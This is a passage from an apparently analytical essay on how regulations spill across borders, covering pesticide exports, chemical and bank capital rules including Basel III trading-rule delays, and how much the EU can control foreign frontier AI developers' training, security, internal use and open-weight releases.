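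The convention gives importing countries information and a right to refuse imports, but it does not ban the trade. A chemical can be added to the list only if all members agree, and a few governments have repeatedly blocked the listing of the weedkiller paraquat. The Swiss company Syngenta defends its exports by saying that it respects the sovereignty of importing countries, whose farming needs differ. That argument is stronger for a country with enough scientists to judge the risk than for one that has to rely on the exporter's information.

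Some countries have gone further. A French law restricting exports took effect in 2022, but it covered only finished products, so companies could still export the pure active ingredients. Belgium followed with a decree in May 2025. Public Eye reports that Syngenta moved some of its activities to Germany, in particular from France, which is regulatory arbitrage inside the EU. An EU-wide ban would prevent this, but companies could still move production to other continents.

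Human Rights Watch's *The EU's Double Standard on Toxic Pesticides* (2025) recounts that the European Commission promised in 2020 to ban exports of pesticides banned in the EU, and planned to propose a law by the end of 2023. In December 2024 Denmark, France, Sweden and four other countries urged the Commission to act, but it has not. Euronews' *EU exports of banned pesticides surge despite Brussels' pledge to stop* (4 December 2026) reported that the exports were still growing.

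### The retreat since 2025

The EU and the United States have both recently moved to loosen their chemical rules. Congress is considering changes to the 2016 chemical safety law, and hearings began on the third day of the second Trump administration, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *How our bedrock chemical safety law, the Lautenberg Act, protects us*. In September 2025 the EPA proposed judging the risk of each use of a chemical separately, instead of the chemical as a whole, and taking workers' protective equipment into account. Both changes would make it easier to find a use acceptable.

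American chemical companies complain that the EPA takes too long to approve new chemicals and that this drives innovation abroad. Europe, a main competitor, requires more data, but a company there can usually start production three weeks after submitting a complete registration. In the US, the EPA must make a finding on each new chemical before production can start. The complaint is therefore more about delay than about weaker safety rules elsewhere.

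In 2020 the European Commission promised to strengthen REACH, and it originally planned to publish a proposal by the end of 2022. It had postponed the proposal several times before Trump returned to office. The Commission's quality-control body, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, rejected a draft in September 2025, and on 27 April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told the European Parliament that there would be no proposal. According to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026), she said it would be wrong to reopen the law when companies needed legal certainty and predictability. Weizman (2026) reported in March, in *Brussels prepares closed-door rewrite of EU chemical rules*, that the chemical lobby had pressed the Commission to drop the revision. The Commission now plans smaller changes that need the approval of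 member states but not of the Parliament.

Abandoning the revision left REACH unchanged, but a separate simplification package loosens some rules. Ministers approved it on 19 November 2026, and it delays revised rules on chemical labels from 2028 to 2030, according to The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026). It also reduces reporting duties and simplifies rules for cosmetics and fertilisers. According to Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law, the Commission expected the package to save industry at least €363 million a year and presented it as part of its efforts to boost competitiveness. The Commission has also proposed wider exemptions from chemical rules for defence manufacturers, but its aim there is to speed up arms production.

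"Competitiveness" implies a comparison with foreign rivals, so level playing field arguments probably played some part. But officials cited paperwork, cost and uncertainty, not weaker American rules. European chemical makers also face high energy prices and cheap Chinese products, which would hurt them even if every country had adopted REACH. Roswall responded to foreign competition by calling for better enforcement of REACH on imports, according to pinfa's *REACH revision abandoned* (2026), a newsletter from makers of flame retardants.

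## Do weak bank rules at home loosen rules and raise risk abroad?

Late and weak American bank rules have recently helped to loosen rules abroad, at least for trading. Since 2024 Britain and the EU have delayed or weakened new capital requirements, and both gave American delay as a reason. The evidence on whether weak rules at home raise risk abroad is less clear. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, banks shifted business from strict countries to lax ones, and in one study banks with stricter rules at home lent less carefully abroad.

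### What capital does

A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have at stake. Suppose a bank lends $100, using $92 borrowed from depositors and others and $8 from its shareholders. It can lose $8 and still repay everyone it owes. With only $4 from shareholders, a loss of $5 would leave it unable to repay them all, and the cost would fall on its depositors, the government that insures them or other banks.

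Capital costs a bank more than borrowing because shareholders take the first losses and so expect a higher return. If they want 12 percent a year and the bank's lenders want 4 percent, the bank with $8 of capital needs to earn $4.64 a year on its $100 loan to cover its funding. The bank with $4 needs only $4.32, so on a $1 billion loan it can charge $3.2 million a year less. These figures exaggerate the advantage, because shareholders in a safer bank should accept a lower return. Economists disagree about how much of the gap remains, but government guarantees for banks and taxes that favour debt preserve some of it.

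A capital requirement resembles a process standard because a company that borrows from a Japanese bank gets the same money however much capital the bank has, and officials can't stop the loan at the border. The host country can regulate a foreign bank's local subsidiary, which is a separate company with its own capital, but it relies mostly on the bank's home country to regulate a local branch.

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, has tried to solve this problem by agreeing on minimum standards. It has no legal power, so the standards take effect only when members write them into their own law, which they can do late, partly or not at all.

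### The accord of 1988

Mexico announced in August 1982 that it could not pay its foreign debts, and other Latin American governments soon followed. The biggest American banks had lent these countries more than their own capital. In 1983 Congress passed the International Lending Supervision Act, which required regulators to set minimum capital levels. American bankers objected that their foreign rivals, especially the Japanese, held much less capital. To address this, the act also directed the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury to encourage other governments to strengthen their own banks' capital.

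Talks in Basel were going slowly when American regulators and the Bank of England announced a joint standard in January 1987. This raised the prospect that foreign banks would have to meet the standard to do business in New York and London. The other members of the Committee then agreed to a similar one, which the Committee published in July 1988. It gave internationally active banks until the end of 1992 to hold capital worth at least 8 percent of their assets, weighted by risk. Banks needed at least $8 of capital for every $100 lent to companies, $4 for every $100 of mortgages and none for loans to rich countries' governments. Japan won a concession that let its banks count as capital part of the unrealised gains on shares they owned.

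The political scientist Ethan Kapstein argued that the accord solved a dilemma every regulator faced. Regulators wanted safe banks, but a country that tightened its rules alone would put its own banks at a disadvantage. After the debt crisis they came to agree on the need for more bank capital and on how to measure it, and American and British leadership turned that agreement into a standard. In his account, the accord worked like a treaty that resolves a prisoner's dilemma, and everyone gained.

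Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argued in 1998 that the accord redistributed wealth. American politicians needed to satisfy both voters angry about the banks' losses and bankers afraid of Japanese competition. An international standard could please both by making foreign banks bear some of the cost. Other governments went along because their banks risked losing access to New York and London, and Japan would have been better off without the accord.

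John Wagster found in 1996 that shareholders in Japanese banks gained as the accord took shape. This counts against Oatley and Nabors's redistribution account, because the banks should have lost value if they were right about the outcome. But the concession on share gains may simply have been generous enough to undo what the Americans intended.

Neither account disputes that the United States tightened its own rules first. As with CFCs, American firms wanted strict rules abroad because they faced strict rules at home. In the 1988 accord, the level playing field argument raised foreign standards, but only because Congress had made it hard for American banks to get equal rules by weakening those at home.

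### Lending to laxer countries

Economists have since measured how much differences in rules lead banks to move their business. The largest study of lending, *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (Houston, Lin and Ma, 2012), covers lending and investment in 120 countries by banks from 26 mostly rich countries between 1996 and 2007. The data are grouped by the bank's nationality, so a loan from an American bank's London branch to a British company counts as American.

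Houston and colleagues measured the strictness of bank rules with three worldwide surveys of regulators. They estimated how the annual growth of one country's bank claims on another depended on the rules in both, controlling for distance, language, income and permanent differences between countries. These claims grew by an average of 2.89 percent a year. The table shows how many percentage points a one-standard-deviation increase in strictness added to or subtracted from that growth.

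| Stricter | In the banks' home country | In the country receiving the money |
|---|---|---|
| Capital rules | +1.05 | −0.77 |
| Powers of bank supervisors | +1.29 | −1.15 |
| Disclosure in banks' accounts | +1.6 | −0.93 |

Strict rules at home led banks to send more money abroad, and they sent less to countries with strict rules of their own. These effects are large compared with the average growth rate, but growth rates varied so much (the standard deviation was 11.32) that capital rules explain little of the difference between any two countries. Houston and colleagues also found that, among 301 large banks, those from stricter countries were more likely to have a subsidiary or branch in a laxer one.

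Lax rules attracted little money on their own, but much more when the receiving country was rich and protected property and creditors well. In a separate estimate, a one-standard-deviation improvement in creditors' rights raised the growth of total inflows by 6 percentage points, about five times the effect of a similar change in disclosure rules. Poor countries with weak courts therefore had little to gain from cutting their bank rules, while rich countries with reliable courts, such as the United States, had more to gain.

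The main doubt is about causation, because governments may change their rules in response to the money coming in. Houston and colleagues tried to address this by predicting each country's rules from factors such as its latitude, ethnic mix and years of independence. This works only if latitude affects foreign bank lending solely through bank rules, which is hard to believe. They also had only three measurements of each country's rules over twelve years.

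Even if the estimates are right, they show only that business moves. The same data don't clearly show that governments responded by loosening their rules. Houston and colleagues compared the surveys and noted that between 1999 and 2006 most countries tightened their restrictions on what banks may do, though some, including Mexico, Belgium, Oman and Romania, eased them.

### Strict at home, careless abroad

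A country's lax rules could also harm others if its banks brought bad lending practices to other countries. In *When the cat's away the mice will play* (2013), Ongena, Popov and Udell tested how a bank's home rules affect its lending abroad. They examined lending by 155 banks from different home countries to 9,613 firms in 1,976 localities across 16 European countries.

Popov (2012), *Does regulation at home affect bank risk-taking abroad?*, found that banks lent less carefully abroad when their home country put tighter restrictions on their activities. Higher minimum capital requirements at home had a similar but weaker effect. A bank that can't profit from risky business at home may look for it somewhere its own supervisor is less likely to notice. The effects were stronger where home supervision was less efficient, which fits this explanation. The paper concludes that reducing banks' risk-taking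 in one market may push it into another.

The published study also found that banks lent less carefully abroad when new banks could easily enter their home market, perhaps because competition there had cut their profits. That result deserves less trust because Ongena and colleagues reported the opposite in a November 2011 draft, where higher barriers to entry went with lower lending standards abroad. The finding about restrictions on activities is the same in both versions.

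These results contradict the simple prediction that lightly regulated banks export risk. If anything, banks would take slightly less risk abroad if their home country loosened its capital rules, because they could take it at home. Foreigners could still be hurt if the banks then failed, as the failure of Lehman Brothers in New York showed in 2008. The study measured the standards applied to loans abroad, not how likely the whole bank was to collapse. But it does suggest that a host country should worry more about poor supervision in a bank's home country than about lenient rules there.

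Both studies use data from before or just at the start of the financial crisis. Ichiue, who studied 2007 to 2013, points out that stricter rules can also shrink a bank's business everywhere, including abroad. Foreign claims fell in those years, and home countries' rules contributed more to the fall than host countries' rules did. Strict home rules can therefore lead banks to expand abroad in a boom and cut back there after a crash.

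### Buying a foreign bank

Banks can also escape strict rules by buying a bank in another country. *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions* (Taboada, 2015) summarises a study by Taboada and Andrew Karolyi of 916 cross-border and 7,297 domestic acquisitions involving banks from 78 countries between 1995 and 2012. Cross-border buyers were more likely to come from countries with stronger supervision, stricter capital requirements and more restrictions on banks' activities.

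Karolyi and Taboada asked whether this was harmful. A bank might buy abroad to take reckless risks that its own regulator forbids, or it might be escaping rules that stop it from doing sensible business, and bring the habits of a well-supervised bank with it. To judge between these explanations, they looked at how share prices moved when the banks announced a deal. The target's shares rose more if the buyer came from a country with stricter capital rules and better regulation. Buyers from strict countries also did not necessarily choose the countries with the weakest regulation. Taboada therefore considers the arbitrage mostly benign.

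The second finding supports that conclusion better than the first does. Share prices measure gains to shareholders, and a bank is worth more to them if it can leave its losses to a foreign government's deposit insurance. Taboada mentions that buyers may extract subsidies from the host country's taxpayers, but a rise in the target's share price cannot rule this out. Ralph Winter's defence of Delaware has the same weakness when people other than the investors bear the losses.

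### The last Basel III reforms

The most recent round of capital reform gives more direct evidence that governments respond to American rules. The Basel Committee wrote the Basel III standards after the 2008 crisis and completed the last part between 2016 and 2019. That part includes limits on how far banks may use their own risk models to reduce their capital requirements, such as an "output floor" that stops a bank's total from falling below 72.5 percent of what the standard formulas would give. It also includes the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), which rewrites the rules for losses on shares, bonds and derivatives that banks hold for trading, because banks had held too little capital against those losses in 2008.

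Members of the Committee agreed to apply the trading rules from January 2022, then postponed the date to January 2023 because of the pandemic. By mid-2024, Canada and Japan had applied the rules but the United States had not. American regulators had published a strict proposal in 2023, and American banks fought it, partly by arguing that it would put them at a disadvantage to European banks. Britain and the EU then began to hold off on applying the rules.

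| Date | Decision | New starting date |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | The EU postpones its trading rules by a year | January 2026 |
| September 2024 | Britain delays its whole package by six months | January 2026 |
| January 2025 | Britain delays the package by another year | January 2027 |
| June 2025 | The EU postpones its trading rules again | January 2027 |
| March 2026 | American regulators publish a softer proposal | None |
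| June 2026 | The EU adopts three years of relief from its trading rules | January 2027 |

In January 2025, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, was unusually frank about why it was delaying stricter rules. The Bank said in its news release that the delay would give American plans time to become clearer, and it also mentioned "competitiveness and growth considerations". The regulator shortened the transition to keep 1 January 2030 as the date for full implementation, so the delay postponed the stricter rules without weakening them. However, it did pause a data collection that it needed for updating individual banks' requirements.

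The EU and Britain first delayed their rules because they did not know when the American rules would take effect, not because those rules were weak. When the EU postponed its trading rules in July 2024, the American proposal was still the 2023 version, which was stricter than the EU's.

On 19 March 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued three proposals that rescinded the 2023 Basel capital proposal, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). The new plan would cut banks' capital requirements by about 5 percent, whereas the earlier one might have raised them by as much as 20 percent, according to the Chinese financial news site 中财网's *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (2026). The new plan also rejected the output floor, which left the EU with difficult decisions, according to Wilkes's *Europe's next chore* (2026). It still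 had no deadline, and Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) reported in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that without one, banks' risk teams would struggle to get the money and staff to prepare.

The American rules were not final in early December 2026, but Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that the Fed planned to finish them by the end of the year. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), the Fed was also preparing to settle the extra capital charge on the largest banks, which the industry hopes to reduce.

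### A law that looks over its shoulder

The EU could react quickly because Article 461a of the Capital Requirements Regulation, as amended in 2024, requires the European Commission to monitor how other countries apply the trading rules. If they deviate significantly, the Commission may postpone the EU's rules by up to two years and amend them for up to three years, to keep an international level playing field.

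Article 461a makes it easier to loosen a rule that took years to pass. Changing an EU regulation normally takes a Commission proposal, amendments and votes in the European Parliament, and agreement among member states. Under Article 461a, the Commission writes a "delegated act", which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council of member governments objects.

Legislators included the clause because customers of banks' trading businesses can easily deal with a bank in another country. A pension fund in Amsterdam can buy a derivative from a bank in New York, but a bakery in Lyon that wants an overdraft has to borrow from a bank that lends in Lyon. Anu Bradford calls business like the bakery's, which can't easily move abroad, an inelastic target.

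By June 2025 the Commission had used both years of postponement, so it turned to its other power. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), adopted on 4 June, lets the trading rules start on 1 January 2027 but cancels much of their effect until the end of 2029.

The most important measure is a multiplier that each bank calculates for itself. Suppose the old rules required a bank to hold €500 million against its trading, and the new ones, after all the other relief, would require €650 million. The bank multiplies its new requirement by the ratio of the old to the new, about 0.77, which brings it back to €500 million. It recalculates the multiplier every three months. A bank whose requirement is lower under the new rules keeps the reduction. Banks that use only the simplest method cannot use the multiplier, but for the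 rest, the reform can lower requirements and cannot raise them until 2030.

Other measures soften the rules themselves. The new standard tests a bank's risk model against its actual pricing of trades, and trading desks that fail must use the standard formula, which usually requires more capital. This requirement will not apply until 2030. Banks may also model a risk if they have seen two real prices for it in a year, instead of the usual 24, although they must then assume that it would take longer to sell. They also get a 10 percent discount on the main part of the standard formula.

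The European Commission said it was temporarily adjusting its Basel III market risk rules because "uncertainties and divergences, particularly in the US" threatened a level international playing field. It wrote that the amendments dealt with points on which other countries' deviations "have been identified or are extremely likely", so some of the relief anticipated foreign rules that did not yet exist. Maria Luís Albuquerque, the commissioner for financial services, said that Europe's banks must be able to "compete on equal terms with their international peers" (European Commission, *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*). The banking lobby AFME (2026) welcomed a multiplier that "effectively offsets increases" in capital until 2029.

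The act also describes a less obvious effect of the American delay on Europe. Banks need to buy data from specialist companies to show that they have seen enough real prices. Few banks anywhere were using the new models, so few companies had developed the data, and European banks faced higher requirements as a result. A rule can therefore cost the first markets to adopt it more than it would if every large market adopted it. European banks would have faced this problem even if none had complained about competition.

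The Parliament and the Council had three months to object and could extend the period by three more. The act was still under scrutiny in August, according to the European Banking Authority's *3rd FRTB DA Technical issues and Supervisory Benchmarking* (2026). By then the authority had issued a letter advising national supervisors how to treat a related rule once the act applied. Neither the Parliament nor the Council appears to have objected before the longest possible scrutiny period ended in early December.

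### How much of this was American?

The Commission's explanation is weaker evidence than it looks. Article 461a permits relief only to keep a level playing field, so the Commission had to cite foreign rules whatever its real motive was. It is also easier for a regulator to blame the United States than to admit giving in to its own banks.

Some of the relief could have been defended even without foreign competition. The European Commission noted that trading desks had failed the model test for reasons that may have had nothing to do with bad models, and banks everywhere had complained about the data requirement. In announcing the June act, the Commission also cited its aim of developing the EU's capital markets. British regulators had been under pressure to help the economy grow, and since 2023 British law has given the Prudential Regulation Authority a secondary objective of supporting the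 country's international competitiveness and growth. That objective is subject to international standards, but a delay is easy to justify when the most important member has not yet applied the standard.

Canada and Japan went ahead with the reforms despite the American delay, which shows that other countries did not have to wait. Canada is the stronger evidence because its big banks do a lot of business in the United States. But Canada has not applied the reforms in full. In February 2025 its regulator indefinitely postponed further increases in its output floor, then 67.5 percent, because it was unclear when other countries would apply the reforms. Wood (2026), in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*, reported in September that Bank of Montreal and UBS, which already follow the trading rules, think their regulators could still opt for the softer American ones, though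 both banks have an interest in saying so.

The best evidence for American influence is that the EU treated its trading rules and its lending rules differently. The Commission considers that the EU has fully implemented every Basel III standard except the trading rules since 1 January 2025. That overstates it, since EU law lowers capital requirements for loans to small firms and to companies without credit ratings, which European governments wanted for their own reasons. Still, the EU applied the lending rules on time and kept them, including the output floor, while the United States had applied none of the package. If the main cause had been political pressure for growth, lending would have been the obvious place for relief, because European companies depend heavily on bank loans. The EU instead gave relief on trading, where customers can most easily switch to an American bank.

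This comparison is not conclusive, because Article 461a covers only trading, and changing the lending rules would have required ordinary legislation. But legislators limited the article to trading because of foreign competition, and the theory of mobile targets predicts this pattern. Restricting it to trading also limits the damage, since trading accounts for a small part of most European banks' capital requirements.

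None of these decisions weakened any country's existing rules. Governments instead declined to strengthen them, which is one form of a race to the bottom. European banks that use the multiplier will hold about as much capital against trading as they do under the previous rules, which regulators adopted as a stopgap after 2008. The banks must also keep reporting the old calculation alongside the new one, so supervisors will know how much capital the relief saves the banks.

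The temporary relief may become permanent, though banks have not won everything they asked for. Wilkes (2026), in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*, reported in May that the Commission would start work on permanent rules later in the year, again to keep a level playing field with the United States. On 3 December, Wilkes (2026), in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*, wrote that the Commission would probably drop a discount on the standard formula, and that dealers wanted a different adjustment to reflect the lower risk of holding many kinds of asset at once.

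### Clauses that pull up and clauses that pull down

The American act of 1983 and the European clause of 2024 both took foreign bank rules into account, but they had opposite effects. The American act set higher standards at home and directed officials to persuade other countries to match them. Access to New York and London gave foreign governments a reason to agree. The European clause, Article 461a, lets the Commission lower the EU's standards to match those of other countries, which lose nothing as a result.

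In theory, a government can keep standards high by promising to match a rival's rules, even if the rival loosens them. In the prisoner's dilemma between two governments, if A knows that B will copy whatever it does, A cannot gain by being lax alone. Either both countries will be strict, which is worth 3 to each, or both will be lax, which is worth 2 to each, so A chooses to be strict.

It had no such effect on the United States. The American regulators who softened the 2023 proposal were responding to their own banks and to a new administration, and nothing suggests that they feared losing an advantage over Europe. A matching clause deters only a government that wants to be laxer than its rivals. If a government would choose lax rules regardless of what others do, the clause spreads those rules to other countries. Europe could have put pressure on American banks, which earn large sums from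 European clients, but Article 461a did not do so.

The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, has no clause that lets the Commission suspend developers' duties because another country lacks them. American rules can still influence the Act, but the EU would have to pass a new law to give frontier companies the kind of relief its banks got through a delegated act.

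## How much of what an AI company does can a foreign market control?

A country that buys its AI from abroad can control the service its residents use fairly well. It has much less control over how the foreign company trains its models, guards them against theft or uses them internally, and some of the most serious risks arise in these areas. The EU is the best test of how much a foreign market can control, because it has strict rules and few frontier companies of its own.

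Researchers began forecasting the AI Act's influence abroad before it became law. Brookings published Engler's *The EU AI Act will have global impact* in 2022. Siegmann and Anderljung's forecasts followed in August, when EU governments were still arguing over whether the Act should cover general-purpose models at all. Both came out before ChatGPT existed. Almada and Radu wrote *The Brussels Side-Effect* in February 2024, when the text was almost final. Crum wrote in August 2025, the month the duties for general-purpose models began to apply.

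### Bradford's conditions

Bradford's five conditions are a large market, capable regulators, strict rules, a target that cannot move away and a product that companies cannot cheaply make in different versions for different markets.

The European market is large enough that leaving it would hurt AI companies. Siegmann and Anderljung estimated the EU's share of the world AI market at about 20 percent based on AI spending, 22 percent based on software sales and 15 percent based on economic output. They treated 15 percent as the minimum. They also argued that a few large companies selling worldwide are more likely to apply EU rules abroad than many small local ones. Crum doubted that AI would stay so concentrated, because customers can easily swap one model for another and the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a strong model efficiently. Crum's view fits the businesses that build applications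 on top of models, but probably only about a dozen developers have crossed the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

It is less clear whether the EU has the regulators it needs. When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it expected each member state to hire 1 to 25 extra people to enforce it, which critics called far too few. Lawmakers later put a single AI Office inside the Commission in charge of supervising general-purpose models, so an American developer mostly deals with one regulator instead of 27. Almada and Radu thought the EU's decades of experience with product safety would help. Crum points out that the Act leaves regulators to work out many standards with the companies, and that fines would come only after a long exchange. The Commission has been able to fine model providers for only four months, so there is little evidence yet of what happens to a company that refuses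 to comply.

Siegmann and Anderljung expected the EU to be stricter than the United States, and at the federal level they were right. But the EU is not the strictest on everything. California's SB 53 explicitly covers risks from models that a company uses only internally, while lawyers still disagree about whether the EU's AI Act does. Almada and Radu found the Act strict on banned uses, high-risk systems and models with systemic risk. It requires little more than disclosure for most other AI, and some countries had proposed tougher rules for particular uses, such as the algorithms that recommend content online. So a company that follows EU rules everywhere could still break another country's law.

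The Act mainly targets the use of AI by people in Europe, which cannot easily move elsewhere. Almada and Radu asked whether a company could instead escape by moving its product into a more lenient category. The provider of a high-risk system has some room to do this, because it can declare without outside confirmation that its system is not high-risk. The developer of a general-purpose model has much less room, because the systemic-risk label depends on a computing threshold or a decision by the Commission.

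The forecasters disagreed most about whether companies can split AI into versions. Almada and Radu thought general-purpose models are hard to split, because few companies can afford to build them and the smaller firms that build on them cannot make a European version of a model they don't control. Crum called AI applications "far from non-divisible". Brookings thought the answer depends on the application. LinkedIn's job recommendations draw on one worldwide network of users, so a change made for Europe would tend to affect everyone. But a company that builds separate hiring tools for each employer could follow the EU rules for its European clients alone. These views are mostly compatible, because Almada and Radu were writing about the underlying models and Crum about the products that companies build with them.

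Siegmann and Anderljung were most confident that EU rules would spread abroad for AI in medical devices and in software that manages workers, but these forecasts remain untested because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems.

Their forecast that other governments would copy parts of the Act has been less accurate. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, found that few countries had imitated the Act. Peru had passed two laws that resembled it, and only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar ones. Canada's bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all of the twenty address the same four functions and draw on the same few international documents, but differ in nearly everything else.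 Only the EU and South Korea define the models they cover by both a property of the model itself and a numerical threshold. This is closer to Crum's theory, in which governments borrow selectively from each other, than to a Brussels effect.

Where the EU's AI Act spreads, its gaps may spread too, which Almada and Radu call a "side effect". The EU wrote the Act as a product safety law, an approach that works better for risks engineers can measure than for harm to rights or democracy. Companies and governments elsewhere may assume that meeting EU standards is enough and neglect whatever those standards leave out.

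### Why one training run favours one standard

A developer first trains a model on an enormous amount of data, which can occupy thousands of chips for months. It then fine-tunes the model, training it further on a much smaller set of examples to shape how it behaves. Finally, it adds other software, such as filters that block dangerous requests and the app that customers see.

Siegmann and Anderljung argued that keeping two versions of a model is more expensive when a rule requires a change earlier in this process. As an invented example, suppose a training run costs $1 billion, and a strict market requires the developer to spend another $20 million removing dangerous material from the data. After that, offering the same model in lax markets adds no cost. Training a second model without the precaution would cost another $1 billion and recover none of the $20 million. The developer would do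 it only if the precaution made the first model so much worse that customers elsewhere would pay over $1 billion more for the second.

A filter has the opposite cost structure. Suppose screening each request costs a hundredth of a cent, and customers in lax markets send 500 billion requests a year. Screening them costs $50 million a year. The developer can avoid this by checking where each request comes from and switching the filter off outside the strict market, which might cost $1 million in engineering work. In the earlier model of a firm's choice, F is much smaller than c·q_l, so the developer follows the strict rule only in the strict market.

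Carmakers already vary their software by market. After European rules changed in 2018, Tesla used an update to reduce what its Autopilot driver assistance could do in Europe, and did not change its cars elsewhere.

Fine-tuning falls between these cases. It costs far less than the original training, so a developer could fine-tune a cautious model for Europe and a more permissive one for other countries. But it would have to test, document and maintain both, and could reuse less of its European paperwork elsewhere.

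Sometimes a company can cheaply either comply everywhere or make separate versions for different markets, and its choice depends on how each option would affect its reputation. The Act requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI. Brookings expected websites to add the notice worldwide, because companies would not build a second chatbot just to avoid one line of text. It was less sure about phone apps, which companies often make separately for different countries. Siegmann and Anderljung thought worldwide disclosure was plausible if customers came to see it as a sign of honesty.

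Release dates are the easiest thing for a company to vary by market. It can launch a product in the United States first and in Europe once it has done the extra work to comply with European rules, as Siegmann and Anderljung expected some firms to do. European governments then hear complaints that the rules are holding their countries back. A delay may also do little for safety, because a criminal in another country could use the new model to attack a French hospital before the model goes on sale in France.

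### What a host country can check

A strict market's rule may not change a company's conduct abroad, because offering a laxer version there costs little. The rule may also fail in the strict market itself, because nobody there can tell whether the company is obeying it. The table covers both problems for the main things a frontier company does.

| Activity | Is a laxer version for other countries cheap? | Can a host country check compliance? |
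|---|---|---|
| Training | No, because it would take a second training run | Partly, by testing the finished model and demanding records |
| Security of unreleased and released models | No, because one weakly guarded copy undermines the rest | Hardly, without inspecting sites abroad |
| Internal use | Yes, because the company can give its staff a model under any rules it likes | Hardly |
| Testing before release | No, if every country gets the same model at once; yes, if the company launches elsewhere before it finishes testing | Partly, by repeating the tests |
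| Filters on the service | Yes | Yes, by using the service |
| Documentation | Yes for confidential reports, no for published ones | It can check that documents exist, but not easily that they are true |

A host country has the most control over filters, but only for its own residents. Its officials can open an account and check whether the service blocks dangerous requests. If it doesn't, they can fine the company or order it to stop offering the service there. They can do all this without help from the company or its government.

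A European security rule would protect people everywhere if companies followed it. A trained model consists of billions of numbers, known as weights, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's filters. A thief needs only one copy, so a company gains little by protecting the copies in its European data centres and neglecting those in Texas. But a European official can't tell from using a chatbot how well its developer guards the weights in Texas, so a company could promise European regulators good security and save money by neglecting it in both places.

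A company that has paid for a pre-release test of an AI model can use the result in every country, as chemical companies can with the toxicity tests they run under the EU's REACH law. Medical device makers tend to sell one device worldwide partly because repeating safety studies is expensive. If officials get access to an AI model, they can run their own tests and compare the results with the developer's. It is harder for them to learn which tests the developer skipped, or how the model behaved before the developer trained it to refuse dangerous requests.

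When a developer publishes a safety report online for European regulators, people in Seoul or Sacramento can read it too. But the developer can publish less and send the details to the regulator in confidence, and then other countries won't see those details.

### Models that never go on sale

A company's internal use of its own models is the hardest activity for a foreign market to control, because the company may not be selling anything. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*). A company may also choose never to release a model. The most worrying internal use is having a model help design and train its successors, since AI could then improve faster than people can check it.

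Pistillo considers it an open question whether the AI Act covers internal use. It might, because the Act covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems, which could include a developer whose staff in a European office use an unreleased system. The Act also covers systems whose output is used in the EU. But it exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a product goes on the market, and a developer could argue that a model that helps its researchers fits these exemptions. The EU's code of practice lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, but the code is voluntary.

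Even if the Act does apply, a company that disliked the rule could move the work from its European offices to California, with no visible loss to the European market. Only the home country has easy access to the people, computers and records involved, so weak regulation there leaves a larger gap for internal use of AI than for filters.

### Models that anyone can download

A host country loses its control over filters if a developer publishes its model's weights. Anyone can then copy the weights and run the model on their own computers without the filters, or fine-tune it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer doesn't run these copies as a service that officials could order it to change, and it can't recall them.

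The EU can still fine the developer if it does business in Europe, and it can regulate European companies that build products on the model. But customs officers can't stop a person in Lyon from downloading the model from a foreign server. A fine may also be hard to collect if the developer has no European business.

The AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from giving documentation to regulators and to businesses that build on the models, unless a model poses systemic risk, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025). So the law treats the most capable downloadable models as strictly as closed ones, even though it is much harder to enforce once the weights are public.

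When a model's weights can be downloaded, a host country's experts can study it without the developer's permission. But if they find a serious danger, it is already too late to withdraw the model. The best time to act is before the weights are published, and the developer's own government is usually best placed to do so.

### Rules for adapters only

A host country may find it easier to regulate the local firms that adapt foreign models than the foreign companies that make them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show that a weak safety rule that applies only to the adapting firms can make the final product less safe.

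In the simplest version, a developer brings a general-purpose model to a safety level of β₀. A specialist, such as a medical software firm, then adapts it and raises its safety to β₁. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue equals β₁, and the developer receives a share, δ, of it. Each side's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Their profits are:

Developer: δβ₁ − β₀²

Specialist: (1 − δ)β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)²

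Suppose the developer and the specialist share revenue equally, so δ is 0.5. Without regulation, each adds 0.25 to the product's safety, which reaches 0.50. Then the government requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.49, which the product already exceeds. The developer now knows that the specialist must meet this requirement even without its help, so it leaves all the safety work to the specialist. The specialist accepts because it still makes a tiny profit, and the product's safety falls to 0.49.

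The table applies the formulas to this rule and two others.

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 and specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

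A rule that requires less than 0.375 has no effect in this example, because the developer earns more by investing as before. Safety falls most, by about a quarter, when the requirement is just above that level. A rule that requires at least 0.50 cannot lower safety, because the specialist must at least match the unregulated level.

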